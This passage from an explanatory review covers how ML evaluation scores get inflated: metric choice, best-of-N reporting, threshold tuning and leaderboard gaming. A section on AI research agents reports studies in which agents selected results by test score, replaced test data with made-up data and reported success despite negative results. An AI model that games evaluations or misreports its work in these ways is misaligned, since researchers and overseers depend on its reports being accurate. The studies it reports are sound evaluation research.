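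A missing formula can cause serious problems, because macro F1, the most frequent metric in the sample, has two versions. One computes F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Suppose 1,000 cases belong to class X and 100 to class Y, and a classifier gets 100 of the Xs and all of the Ys right. Its macro F1 is 0.18 by the first version and 0.55 by the second. Opitz quotes a team that had trained and validated its system for a 2023 task without knowing that the organisers used the other version.

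Opitz also looked at a 2017 task on the sentiment of tweets, whose organisers had chosen their metric with care. They ranked 37 teams by macro recall, the average of the recall for each class, and declared two joint winners. The team in fifth place had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recall was far more even across the three classes than either winner's. When Opitz counted citations, the winner listed first had 555, the other winner had 271, and none of the next six teams had more than 30. Opitz calls citations a very coarse proxy for popularity, and a single task can't show that rank caused the difference. Still, if later groups build on the papers they cite, the organisers' choice of metric influenced what they built on.

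### Is PR AUC better when positives are rare?

The belief that PR AUC is better than ROC AUC when positives are rare is such a common reason for choosing a metric that researchers have traced its history. The usual argument is that ROC AUC looks too good in such cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, and a classifier finds 80 of them with 495 false alarms. It has wrongly flagged only 5% of the negatives, which looks fine on a ROC curve, but its precision is just 14%. That low precision matters to anyone who wants to use this classifier. Whether PR AUC is better for choosing between two classifiers is a separate question, since both are tested at the same prevalence.

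McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, answered it by writing the two metrics in the same form:

ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR AUC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) · average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

Both averages are taken over the scores t of the positive cases. FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score above t, and flagged(t) is the share of all cases that do. PR AUC divides FPR(t) by flagged(t), which is small when t is high, so false positives with high scores count for more.

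For example, a classifier might rank ten cases from highest to lowest score, with the only two positives second and sixth. Each positive is directly below a negative, and swapping that pair would correct the mistake in their order.

| | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| After swapping ranks 1 and 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| After swapping ranks 5 and 6 | 0.750 | 0.450 |

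ROC AUC rises by the same amount either way, while PR AUC rises more than seven times as much for the correction at the top. McDermott and colleagues proved that, in general, correcting a neighbouring pair in the wrong order raises ROC AUC by the same amount whatever the pair's score, but raises PR AUC more when the score is higher.

They conclude that the choice should depend on what the classifier is for, not on how rare the positives are. A laboratory that can test only the most promising drug molecules cares about the top of the list, so PR AUC suits it. They recommend ROC AUC for cancer screening, where the serious mistake is to miss patients with low scores. This is mostly right, but prevalence still matters a little. It affects the share of cases flagged, and rare positives usually make PR AUC weight the top of the list more heavily, which helps only a user who wants that weighting.

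McDermott and colleagues also recommend ROC AUC when nobody knows how people will use the classifier, because there is then no reason to value one correction over another. This advice is more debatable because, as Flores and colleagues point out, drawing on earlier work by Hand, the classifier's distribution of scores determines how much weight ROC AUC gives each trade-off between misses and false alarms.

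Because PR AUC gives more weight to the highest-scored cases, it can also favour one group of people over another. McDermott and colleagues proved that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate for a group, and positives in that group become rare enough, the correction that raises PR AUC most will almost certainly involve only cases from the other group. They also ran a simulation with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. At each step, they tried a few slight random reorderings of the cases and kept the best. Choosing by PR AUC lowered the ROC AUC of the 1% group, whereas choosing by ROC AUC improved both groups together.

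The effect was milder on real data. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets (on income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care) and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Over all eight comparisons, PR AUC's bias towards the higher-prevalence group grew with the ratio between the two prevalences (rank correlation 0.905). However, the correlation is based on only eight points, and the ratio never reached 3, compared with 5 in the simulation.

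### How the belief spread

To find out where the belief came from, McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million preprints and the proceedings of several conferences. They narrowed the candidates with keywords and two GPT models, then checked the remaining papers by hand. Together with a manual search, this found 424 papers that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it and another 135 cited only papers that never make it, so 71% had no real support in their citations. The count includes any paper that states the belief, whether or not it chose PR AUC for that reason.

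The most cited source, in 144 papers, was Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper on how ROC and precision-recall curves are related. Davis and Goadrich argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative when one class is rare, but not that classifiers should be compared by the area under it. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, trace the belief to the same paper, specifically to an aside that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view". Davis and Goadrich supported the aside with an intuition, not with data. Textbooks, reviews and the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular programming library, then cited their paper.

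The best evidence for PR AUC came later, in 2015, when Saito and Rehmsmeier compared two classifiers that ROC AUC did not separate, although one was much better among the highest-scoring cases. Richardson and colleagues reply that one can restrict the ROC area to false alarm rates up to, say, 10%. In their simulations, this partial area separated the two classifiers and, unlike PR AUC, stayed the same when prevalence changed. Their reply is good, but in making it they concede that the full ROC AUC can miss a difference that matters to some users.

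Researchers still disagree about which metric to use when one class is much rarer than the other. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on methods that predict missing connections in networks, found that the two metrics ranked methods quite differently under these conditions, and recommends PR AUC as the first choice. That difference shows that the choice of metric matters, but not which ranking is right. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, call ROC AUC insufficient for imbalanced clinical data, but want macro F1 and scores for each class reported alongside it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), however, finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and warns against confusing how rare a class is with how serious an error is.

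The belief was still common in 2026. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, repeats it, as do two papers on new methods, *VAE-Inf* (2026) and *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026). The belief can also determine which model a paper presents. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) gives the rarity of many abnormalities as a reason to favour PR AUC, and so tests the classifier with the highest PR AUC on validation data.

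### Why a metric persists

The simplest reason for a field to keep its metric is that old scores can't be converted to a new one. The classifier with 60 true positives, 40 misses and 30 false alarms had an F1 of 0.632. A classifier with 72 true positives, 28 misses and 56 false alarms has the same F1, but its F2 is 0.682, while the first classifier's is 0.612. A reader who has only the F1 can't work out the F2, so a group that wanted to switch would have to obtain the old models or their predictions and score them again.

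That is arithmetic, but there is less direct evidence that it influences what researchers do. For example, *EPI-Trans* (2024), on predicting which stretches of DNA switch on which genes, says it used ROC AUC and PR AUC because they "allowed for comparison with state-of-the-art methods". Familiarity also plays a part. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of tools that check programmers' changes, advises simple classification studies to stick to "commonly understood" metrics such as accuracy and F1.

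Authors also seem to copy their justifications. *EPIPDLF* (2025) and *Predicting enhancer-promoter interactions using a stacking-based ensemble strategy* (2026) address the same DNA problem as *EPI-Trans*. All three explain their metrics in nearly the same words and call ROC AUC suitable for imbalanced data, the opposite of the belief that McDermott and colleagues traced. The close wording is good evidence that authors copy text from other papers, but weaker evidence that copying determined the metric, since these groups might have chosen the same two metrics anyway.

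Organisers' control over which metric ranks entries is well documented, as in HotpotQA and the SemEval tasks. This control plausibly keeps a metric in use after a competition ends, and authors plausibly inherit metrics by extending earlier results tables, but both claims are inferences. None of the surveys asked researchers why they had chosen a metric, and none followed a field that tried to change its metric.

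Using the same metric doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (2024) tested ten programs that compute PR AUC and that, together, had been used in over 3,000 published studies. The programs ranked classifiers differently, and some gave values that were too high.

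## How does reporting only the best result inflate scores?

Even when everyone uses the same metric and computes it correctly, authors can choose which of their results to report. Suppose a group trains twenty equally good classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them on 10,000 cases. Their scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. If the group reports only the highest score, that score will average about 90.56%, although none of the classifiers has a true accuracy above 90%.

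### How large the gain is

The highest of several scores is below a given value only if all of them are. A single score in this example has a 97.7% chance of being below 90.6%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are below it is 0.977 to the power of 20, or about 63%. Repeating this calculation for every possible value, with normally distributed errors, gives the expected highest score.

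| Classifiers tried | Expected best, in standard errors above the true accuracy | Expected best score on 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.00% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.17% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 90.35% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 90.56% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90.75% |

Even half a point can change a leaderboard, because it ranks classifiers by score regardless of how small the gap is. Suppose a second group has an equally good classifier and tests it once. Each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the first group, which reports the best of its 20, has a 20/21 chance of ranking higher, or about 95%.

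The gain is larger on small test sets because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. The best of the twenty would score on average about 91.7% on 1,000 cases and about 95% on 100.

The weakest assumption here is that the scores are independent, since classifiers tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every classifier gets the same 88% of cases right and the same 8% wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the remaining 4%. Each still has a true accuracy of 90%, but their scores now differ only on about 400 cases. The standard deviation there is 10 cases, or 0.1 points, so the expected best of twenty is only about 90.19%. In general, if every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In this example ρ is 8/9, which cuts the gain to a third.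 An unusually easy test set raises all the scores together, so it adds nothing to the gain. The second group still loses to the best of twenty about 95% of the time, ignoring ties, but by a smaller margin.

The group can avoid the problem by choosing its classifier on validation data and then testing only that one. The winner's validation score will be too high, but its expected test score is 90%.

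### Ten thousand seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much the random seed can change a classifier's accuracy. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and so determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data. Picard trained one image classifier 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, for 30 seconds each time, and changed only the seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%.

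With that standard deviation, the theory above gives an expected best of 90.91% for 10,000 runs, close to the 90.83% that Picard found. A researcher who tried only 20 seeds could expect to gain 0.43 points. On CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000 images, independent errors would have given a standard deviation of 0.30. The actual spread was smaller, as one would expect if the runs shared many of their mistakes. Some seeds may also have produced slightly better classifiers, but one can't tell from scores on a single set of images.

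The spread remained after longer training, with an average of 90.70% and a best result of 91.41% over 500 runs. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, Picard tried 50 seeds for each of three pretrained models, and the best run beat the average by 0.20 to 0.26 points. The effect is probably larger than those runs show, because all the runs of a model started from the same pretrained weights and only the final layer was initialised randomly.

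Picard's CIFAR-10 classifier roughly matched the state of the art in 2016, and stronger models may vary less. But Picard says computer vision researchers consider half a point on ImageNet a significant improvement, enough to argue for publication at a selective venue. The gap between the best and worst seeds was nearly half a point for all three models.

### Everything else one can choose

Besides the seed, authors can choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not determine, and which datasets to report. If a new method is exactly as good as its rival, so that it has a 50% chance of winning on each dataset, a group that tries ten datasets has an 83% chance of winning on at least four. It could then publish a table with four wins out of four. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a review of methods for choosing which variables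 a model should use, notes that some studies report results for only some of the datasets they describe, and that others change the metric from one group of datasets to another. There may be innocent reasons for both, such as a program that ran out of memory.

A group may also spend weeks tuning its own method but run the baselines, the older methods in the comparison, on their default settings. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler imbalance. Researchers tend to look for a bug when their own method does badly, but may accept a bad result for a competitor's method.

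How scores are averaged can also change the ranking, as in the biomedical image competitions. If one method scores 10, 20 and 90 on three datasets and another scores 30, 35 and 40, the first has the higher mean (40 against 35) but the second has the higher median (35 against 20). *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports a real case from the search for drug molecules, where one type of model lost its apparent advantage when the mean and median were shown together and the scores were put on a common scale.

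In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) measured how much such choices can change a benchmark's ranking of methods. They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival, tested on 18 datasets. They varied which datasets to include (nine options), the metric (two), how to score a method when it failed to run (four) and how to combine results across datasets (four). A researcher could defend any of the 288 resulting combinations.

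Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of the 288 rankings, and another four reached second place. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, reached third, although it is a reference method that uses no information about the individual patient. Ten of the 13 methods also came last, or tied for last, at least once.

Researchers are unlikely to try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who favours one method, revises one design choice at a time and keeps whichever change helps that method most. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. For 11 of the 13, the process took no more than two changes to the original design.

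The metric and the datasets made the most difference. With both fixed, the other choices usually changed the ranking much less, which supports the case for organisers settling these two in advance. The rankings weren't arbitrary, since one method that used only clinical data came first or second in about half of them. The methods predicted survival, which is not a classification task, and ranks don't show how close the scores were. The experiment also shows what researchers could do, but it isn't evidence that they did it. Herrmann had led the original comparison, and the later work does not question its results.

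### Tuning that nobody reports

A group that runs twenty versions of a classifier and reports only the one with the highest test score is selecting deliberately. Another group might check the test score after each of twenty changes, such as a new learning rate or an added layer, and write up the best version. Its members would probably call this development. But if none of the changes really helps, both groups report the best of about twenty equally good classifiers, and their scores are inflated by the same amount.

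Picard thinks this often happens with seeds. Almost any change to a model also changes how it uses its random numbers, so people who tweak a model are trying new seeds without meaning to. The same search can happen across a whole field, because the major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and reviewers are more likely to accept those with the best scores. Picard concludes that many results are overstated, but that "these methods work".

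Readers usually can't tell deliberate selection from unreported tuning, because both produce the same paper. Nießl and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from a published benchmark study whether its authors chose the metric before or after they saw the results. Intent matters for judging whether anyone behaved badly, but to correct the score a reader needs to know how many versions the authors tried, how much the scores varied, and whether the authors used test data to choose.

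### Why the authors' own method wins

If authors select in these ways, their own methods should win unusually often in their own papers. In *The self‐assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) examined 57 computational biology papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. The authors' method was the best in what Norel and colleagues call "an unreasonable majority of cases", and none of the papers presented a method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two metrics. When authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on every metric.

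Methods won on every metric less often when more metrics were reported, which Norel and colleagues take as evidence that authors report the niche in which their method does well. But this would happen even without selective reporting. If a method had an 80% chance of winning on each metric, and the metrics were unrelated, it would win on both of two 64% of the time and on all of five only 33% of the time. The pattern fits selective reporting but doesn't prove it. Authors who report five metrics also let readers see where the method loses, whatever their reasons for including them.

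The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a conference session on programs that match short pieces of DNA to a genome. Every speaker showed a results table with their own method first and an existing program, Bowtie, second. The blogger sensibly concluded that Bowtie was the best.

Fifteen years later, the same pattern turned up in research on classifiers. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial cases of the rare class to the training data. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own method was best overall, although 41 of these noted some exception. A method that led in one study ranked below the new proposal in every later study that included it. The only study to report no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one with a protocol registered in advance, which is suggestive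 but is only a single case.

New methods might win because they are better. To separate progress from bias, Buchka and colleagues looked at how the same pairs of methods ranked in the papers that introduced the newer method and in later papers by people who had developed neither. The methods prepare raw data from a type of DNA chip and are not classifiers. The newer method ranked higher in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers. In the later papers, it ranked higher in 64.3% of 77 comparisons, with ties counting half.

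If newer methods were no better than older ones, the second figure would be around 50%, so there was some progress, but the papers introducing the new methods exaggerated it. Counting each test, rather than each paper's overall result, narrowed the gap to 83.2% against 61.2%. Buchka and colleagues call their survey illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were which, and they ignored the size of each win.

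### Twenty-seven private variants

The number of attempts behind a published score is usually unknown, but outsiders counted some of those made on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chatbots rather than classifiers. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

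*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and didn't have to publish the scores of those they dropped. From January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, Meta's total was 43. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

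The researchers could not see the private scores, so they estimated the benefit indirectly. In a simulation, trying many variants raised the best score, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

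LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants to differ. In LMArena's own simulation, which used real votes and identical variants, choosing the best of 50 after 3,000 votes added about 11 points. The scores of the researchers' identical copies had overlapping margins of error. LMArena also wrote that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for.

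The margins overlap, but reporting only the best of N scores turns this kind of noise into a higher reported score. Each copy's score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. The operators' figure is lower, probably because they assume more votes for each variant.

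*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, separates two effects that the researchers' simulation combines. One is luck, which fades as the Arena collects new votes on a released model. The other is that some variants are truly better, and helping a company find them is "part of a benchmark's job". This is a good reply on luck, because new votes work like a fresh test set. When a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

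New votes can't remove the advantage of picking the variant that Arena visitors like best. Singh and colleagues note that companies often finish development with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one they release. Arena visitors do prefer such a variant, but it may not be the best choice for someone with other needs. In their first response, the operators said that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that companies could still choose that model by its score, and that the public never learns how the others did.

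### When software runs the experiments

Programs built on language models can now run experiments and write papers about them, and can try many more versions than a person could. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task so that the systems could not know it from their training data. The task was to accept or reject a sequence of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

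In one experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would report whichever metric made them look better. They offered two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one that gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes and one that gave more weight to sequences with many different colours. They then corrupted some test labels so that one metric came out lower than the other. For example, one kind of corruption gave a simple baseline 68.0% on the shape metric and 71.5% on the colour metric.

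The metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended on the order of the instructions. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which the shape metric gave the worse result. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 most often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used substitutes such as F1 or the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose metrics to make its results look better. The choices were still arbitrary, and a reader of the finished paper could not tell that they were.

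Luo and colleagues did find selection by test score. Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use an automatic judge to pick the most promising. The researchers collected sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation result had the worst test result, and left everything else unchanged. A judge that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

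| Candidate chosen (200 trials each) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is strong evidence that the test scores influenced the choice, especially in The AI Scientist v2. It can't be used to estimate how many points such selection adds to a typical paper's score, because validation and test scores usually agree much better than they did here. The selection also didn't require any intention to deceive, since the developers had given the judge access to test results. The judge was doing automatically what a researcher does by repeatedly checking the test score during development.

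The systems also did other things that a reader of their papers could easily miss. When The AI Scientist v2 had to choose 4 datasets out of 20, it took 18% of its choices from the easiest group if it had no information about earlier results, and 47% if it could see the state-of-the-art result for each dataset. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied test data with a subset or with data they had made up. In four such runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, although incorrect labels in the supplied test data should have limited any classifier tested on it to about 70% or 80%.

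Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model, acting as an auditor, could catch these faults. For each of four faults, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, and its F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75. For selection by test score, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%.

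The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones. Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects flagged for it would actually have it.

Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that have since been surpassed, so these rates may not apply to current systems. Follow-up work in 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested research agents on 100 tasks and found that they routinely reached the stated goal by substituting another metric, validating results circularly or concealing negative results. The agents often judged their results correctly but reported success anyway. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews evidence that agents invent some of their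 numbers, but also cites two case studies from 2026 that point to a different fault, selective reporting.

Newer work also offers some support for auditing the records and not just the paper. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves a structured history of its work. Auditors checked claims more accurately with that history than with the records of other agents, though the system's developers ran the comparison themselves.

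## How can a method raise its score without classifying better?

Selective reporting requires several results, but a group can also raise the score of a single trained model, most easily by moving its threshold. The first classifier in the worked examples had an F1 of 0.632 at its original threshold and 0.533 at a lower one. A group that called the model a "new method" at the original threshold and a "baseline" at the lower one could report a gain of 0.10, although both put the cases in the same order. Nobody is likely to do this on purpose, but tuning the new method's threshold while leaving a rival's at the default of 0.5 has a similar effect.

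### The best threshold for F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where the best threshold lies. Suppose a model's scores are accurate probabilities, so that 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are positive. The formula for F1 is the same as

F1 = 2·TP / (number of positives + number of cases flagged)

Flagging one more case, which has a probability s of being positive, adds 2s to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises if 2s is greater than its current value, or in other words if s is greater than F1/2. Going down the list from the most probable case, it therefore pays to keep flagging until the next case has a probability below half the current F1. At that point F1 is as high as it can get, so

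best threshold = best achievable F1 / 2

The threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can achieve, so it is never above 0.5. If the best achievable F1 is 0.64, the threshold is 0.32, which would minimise harm if a miss were about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. If the best achievable F1 is 0.20, the threshold is 0.10, which would minimise harm if a miss were nine times as bad. A weaker classifier therefore needs a lower threshold to maximise F1, even if the harm from each error is the same.

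In the extreme case, a classifier has no information and gives every case the same probability, the prevalence b. If it flags c of n cases, it can expect to find bc positives, and its F1 is about 2bc / (bn + c). This rises with c, so the best policy is to call everything positive, which gives

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

A classifier that gives every case the same probability b, the share of positives in the data, can raise its F1 by flagging every case. Its F1 is then 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.18 for b = 0.1 and 0.67 for b = 0.5. At b = 0.5, flipping a coin for each case would give only 0.50. This agrees with the rule that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1, since half of 0.18 is below 0.1 and half of 0.67 is below 0.5, so every case is above the threshold. At b = 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing and give an F1 of 0. Lowering the threshold enough to flag every case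 raises F1 to 0.18 and reduces accuracy from 0.90 to 0.10, although the classifier still can't tell positives from negatives.

An F1 of 0.18 is obviously poor on its own, but averaging over many labels can hide the fact that a classifier assigns some of them almost at random. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject headings, and set each heading's threshold to maximise its F1. The model tagged 980 articles with "Platypus", almost as many as it tagged with "Adult" (1,063). It had essentially no information about platypuses, probably because a step that compressed the data had discarded the rare words. The best F1 it could reach for that heading was 0.0005, which required tagging articles almost at random.

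### A threshold that looks better than it is

People usually choose a threshold by trying many and keeping the one with the highest F1. Lipton and colleagues warn of a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the threshold with the highest F1 on a limited sample often got that score by luck.

Suppose a classifier gives random scores to ten cases, one of them positive. If the positive ranks r-th, the threshold that maximises F1 on these cases flags the top r and gives an F1 of 2/(r + 1), which averages 0.40 over the ten possible ranks. If the threshold flags the same number of cases in a new set of ten, again with one positive, the average F1 is only 0.16. This is below the 0.18 from flagging every case, which is the highest expected F1 for a classifier with no information.

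More data makes a bad threshold less likely, but only slowly when positives are rare. Lipton and colleagues compared flagging every case as positive with flagging only the highest-scoring one. At prevalence b, that case is positive with probability b, and when it is, the second policy looks better in any sample of fewer than (1 − b)/b² cases. The limit is 90 cases at a prevalence of 10%, but 9,900 at 1% and 999,000 at 0.1%. In their simulations, thresholds chosen on a million cases still flagged far too few when prevalence was very low. Accuracy is much less prone to this problem because the chance of choosing a bad threshold falls exponentially with the number of cases at any prevalence.

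In the ten-case example, a group that picks its threshold on validation data would report a test score of 0.16 on average. If it picks the threshold on the test labels, it reports 0.40, and whoever uses the classifier should expect a lower score on new data. This is best-of-N reporting with thresholds in place of runs. The inflation is usually much smaller for a good classifier on a large test set, but it is never negative, because the best F1 over all thresholds can't be lower than the F1 at a threshold chosen in advance.

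### Two formulas called macro F1

A group can also raise its score by changing a metric's formula and keeping its name. It can do this with the two versions of macro F1 from the SemEval tasks. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) call the mean of the classes' F1 scores "averaged F1". They call the other version "F1 of averages" because it averages precision and recall across the classes first, then computes F1 from those averages. Here are two invented classifiers, both tested on 100 cases of class X and 100 of class Y.

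| | Even classifier | Skewed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Xs it gets right | 60 | 25 |
| Ys it gets right | 60 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Averaged F1 | 0.600 | 0.544 |
| F1 of averages | 0.600 | 0.644 |

Both classifiers get 120 of the 200 cases right. The skewed one labels most cases Y, which gives it high recall and low precision for Y, and the reverse for X. Averaged F1 penalises this imbalance within each class. In F1 of averages, the high precision of one class offsets the low precision of the other, so the skewed classifier ranks first.

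Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1. The two scores are equal only if precision equals recall in every class, and the gap between them can approach 0.5. When they simulated classifiers that guessed at random on two classes, with 95% of cases in one class, F1 of averages reached about 0.56 and averaged F1 only about 0.41. In their simulations with milder imbalance, the gap was up to two percentage points, which is still enough to change a classifier's rank on many leaderboards.

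"Macro F1 and Macro F1" recommends averaged F1, mainly because F1 of averages can give misleadingly high scores to heavily biased classifiers. Neither formula is a mistake. Opitz later remarked that F1 of averages arguably fits the name "macro F1" better, since it takes the harmonic mean last. The problem arises when researchers compare their own F1 of averages with a rival's averaged F1, perhaps without knowing that two formulas exist.

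### Learning hidden labels from a leaderboard

Competition organisers can prevent people from tuning on test labels by keeping the labels secret. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, also splits the labels in two. A public leaderboard shows scores on one part during the competition, and the other part decides the winner. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the split is meant to stop participants from reconstructing labels through repeated submissions.

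A participant who changes one prediction and sees the score rise has learned one label. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a much faster method, which needs no model and no look at the data:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each case, predict the label that most of the kept lists gave.

On 4,000 public labels, a random list scores 50% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the kept lists average about 50.6%. The majority vote combines these small advantages. After 700 submissions, about 350 of them kept, the vote should get roughly 59% of the public labels right. It still gets 50% on labels that the public leaderboard does not use. In general, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places,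 but this barely helps because the method works despite errors of up to 1/√n, or about 0.016 here.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Even without a margin, only about seven of 700 random lists would be expected to set a new record, so the vote has very little information to use. For k submissions and a test set of n examples, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, which hardly grows with k. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later added randomness to make the error shrink faster as the test set grows, at a rate of n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

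Since organisers may not know what margin to choose, Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings barely changed, which suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants. However, Kaggle's own leaderboard had shown little overfitting in that competition, so only simulated attacks tested the protection. A more recent simulation, in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), gave similar results. An attacker who saw every score succeeded in all 20 runs, while an attacker facing a Ladder succeeded in none.

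One of the Ladder's two known weaknesses is that a participant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The other weakness comes from giving readers more information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that if users can weight several criteria as they like, the test set needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the size needed to score every submission accurately. A leaderboard with one criterion reveals information only when a submission sets a new record, but adding criteria lets far more submissions be best at something.

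They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with a variant of the random-guess method. For each submission, they randomly chose which of two existing models would answer each question, and a majority vote decided the final entry. They counted that entry as a false winner whenever it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Scores that the leaderboard revealed | False winners, average of four benchmarks |
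|---|---|
| New records in the overall score | 48.5% |
| Scores by task, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on one | 95.2% |

The final entry never came first on the held-out questions. On one of the benchmarks, revealing only overall improvements of more than half a point reduced false winners to 8.4%, but the rate was still 66.8% when scores were reported by task. Each attack took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Real benchmarks do receive that many submissions, though from many participants. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

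### Better scores for the same explanations

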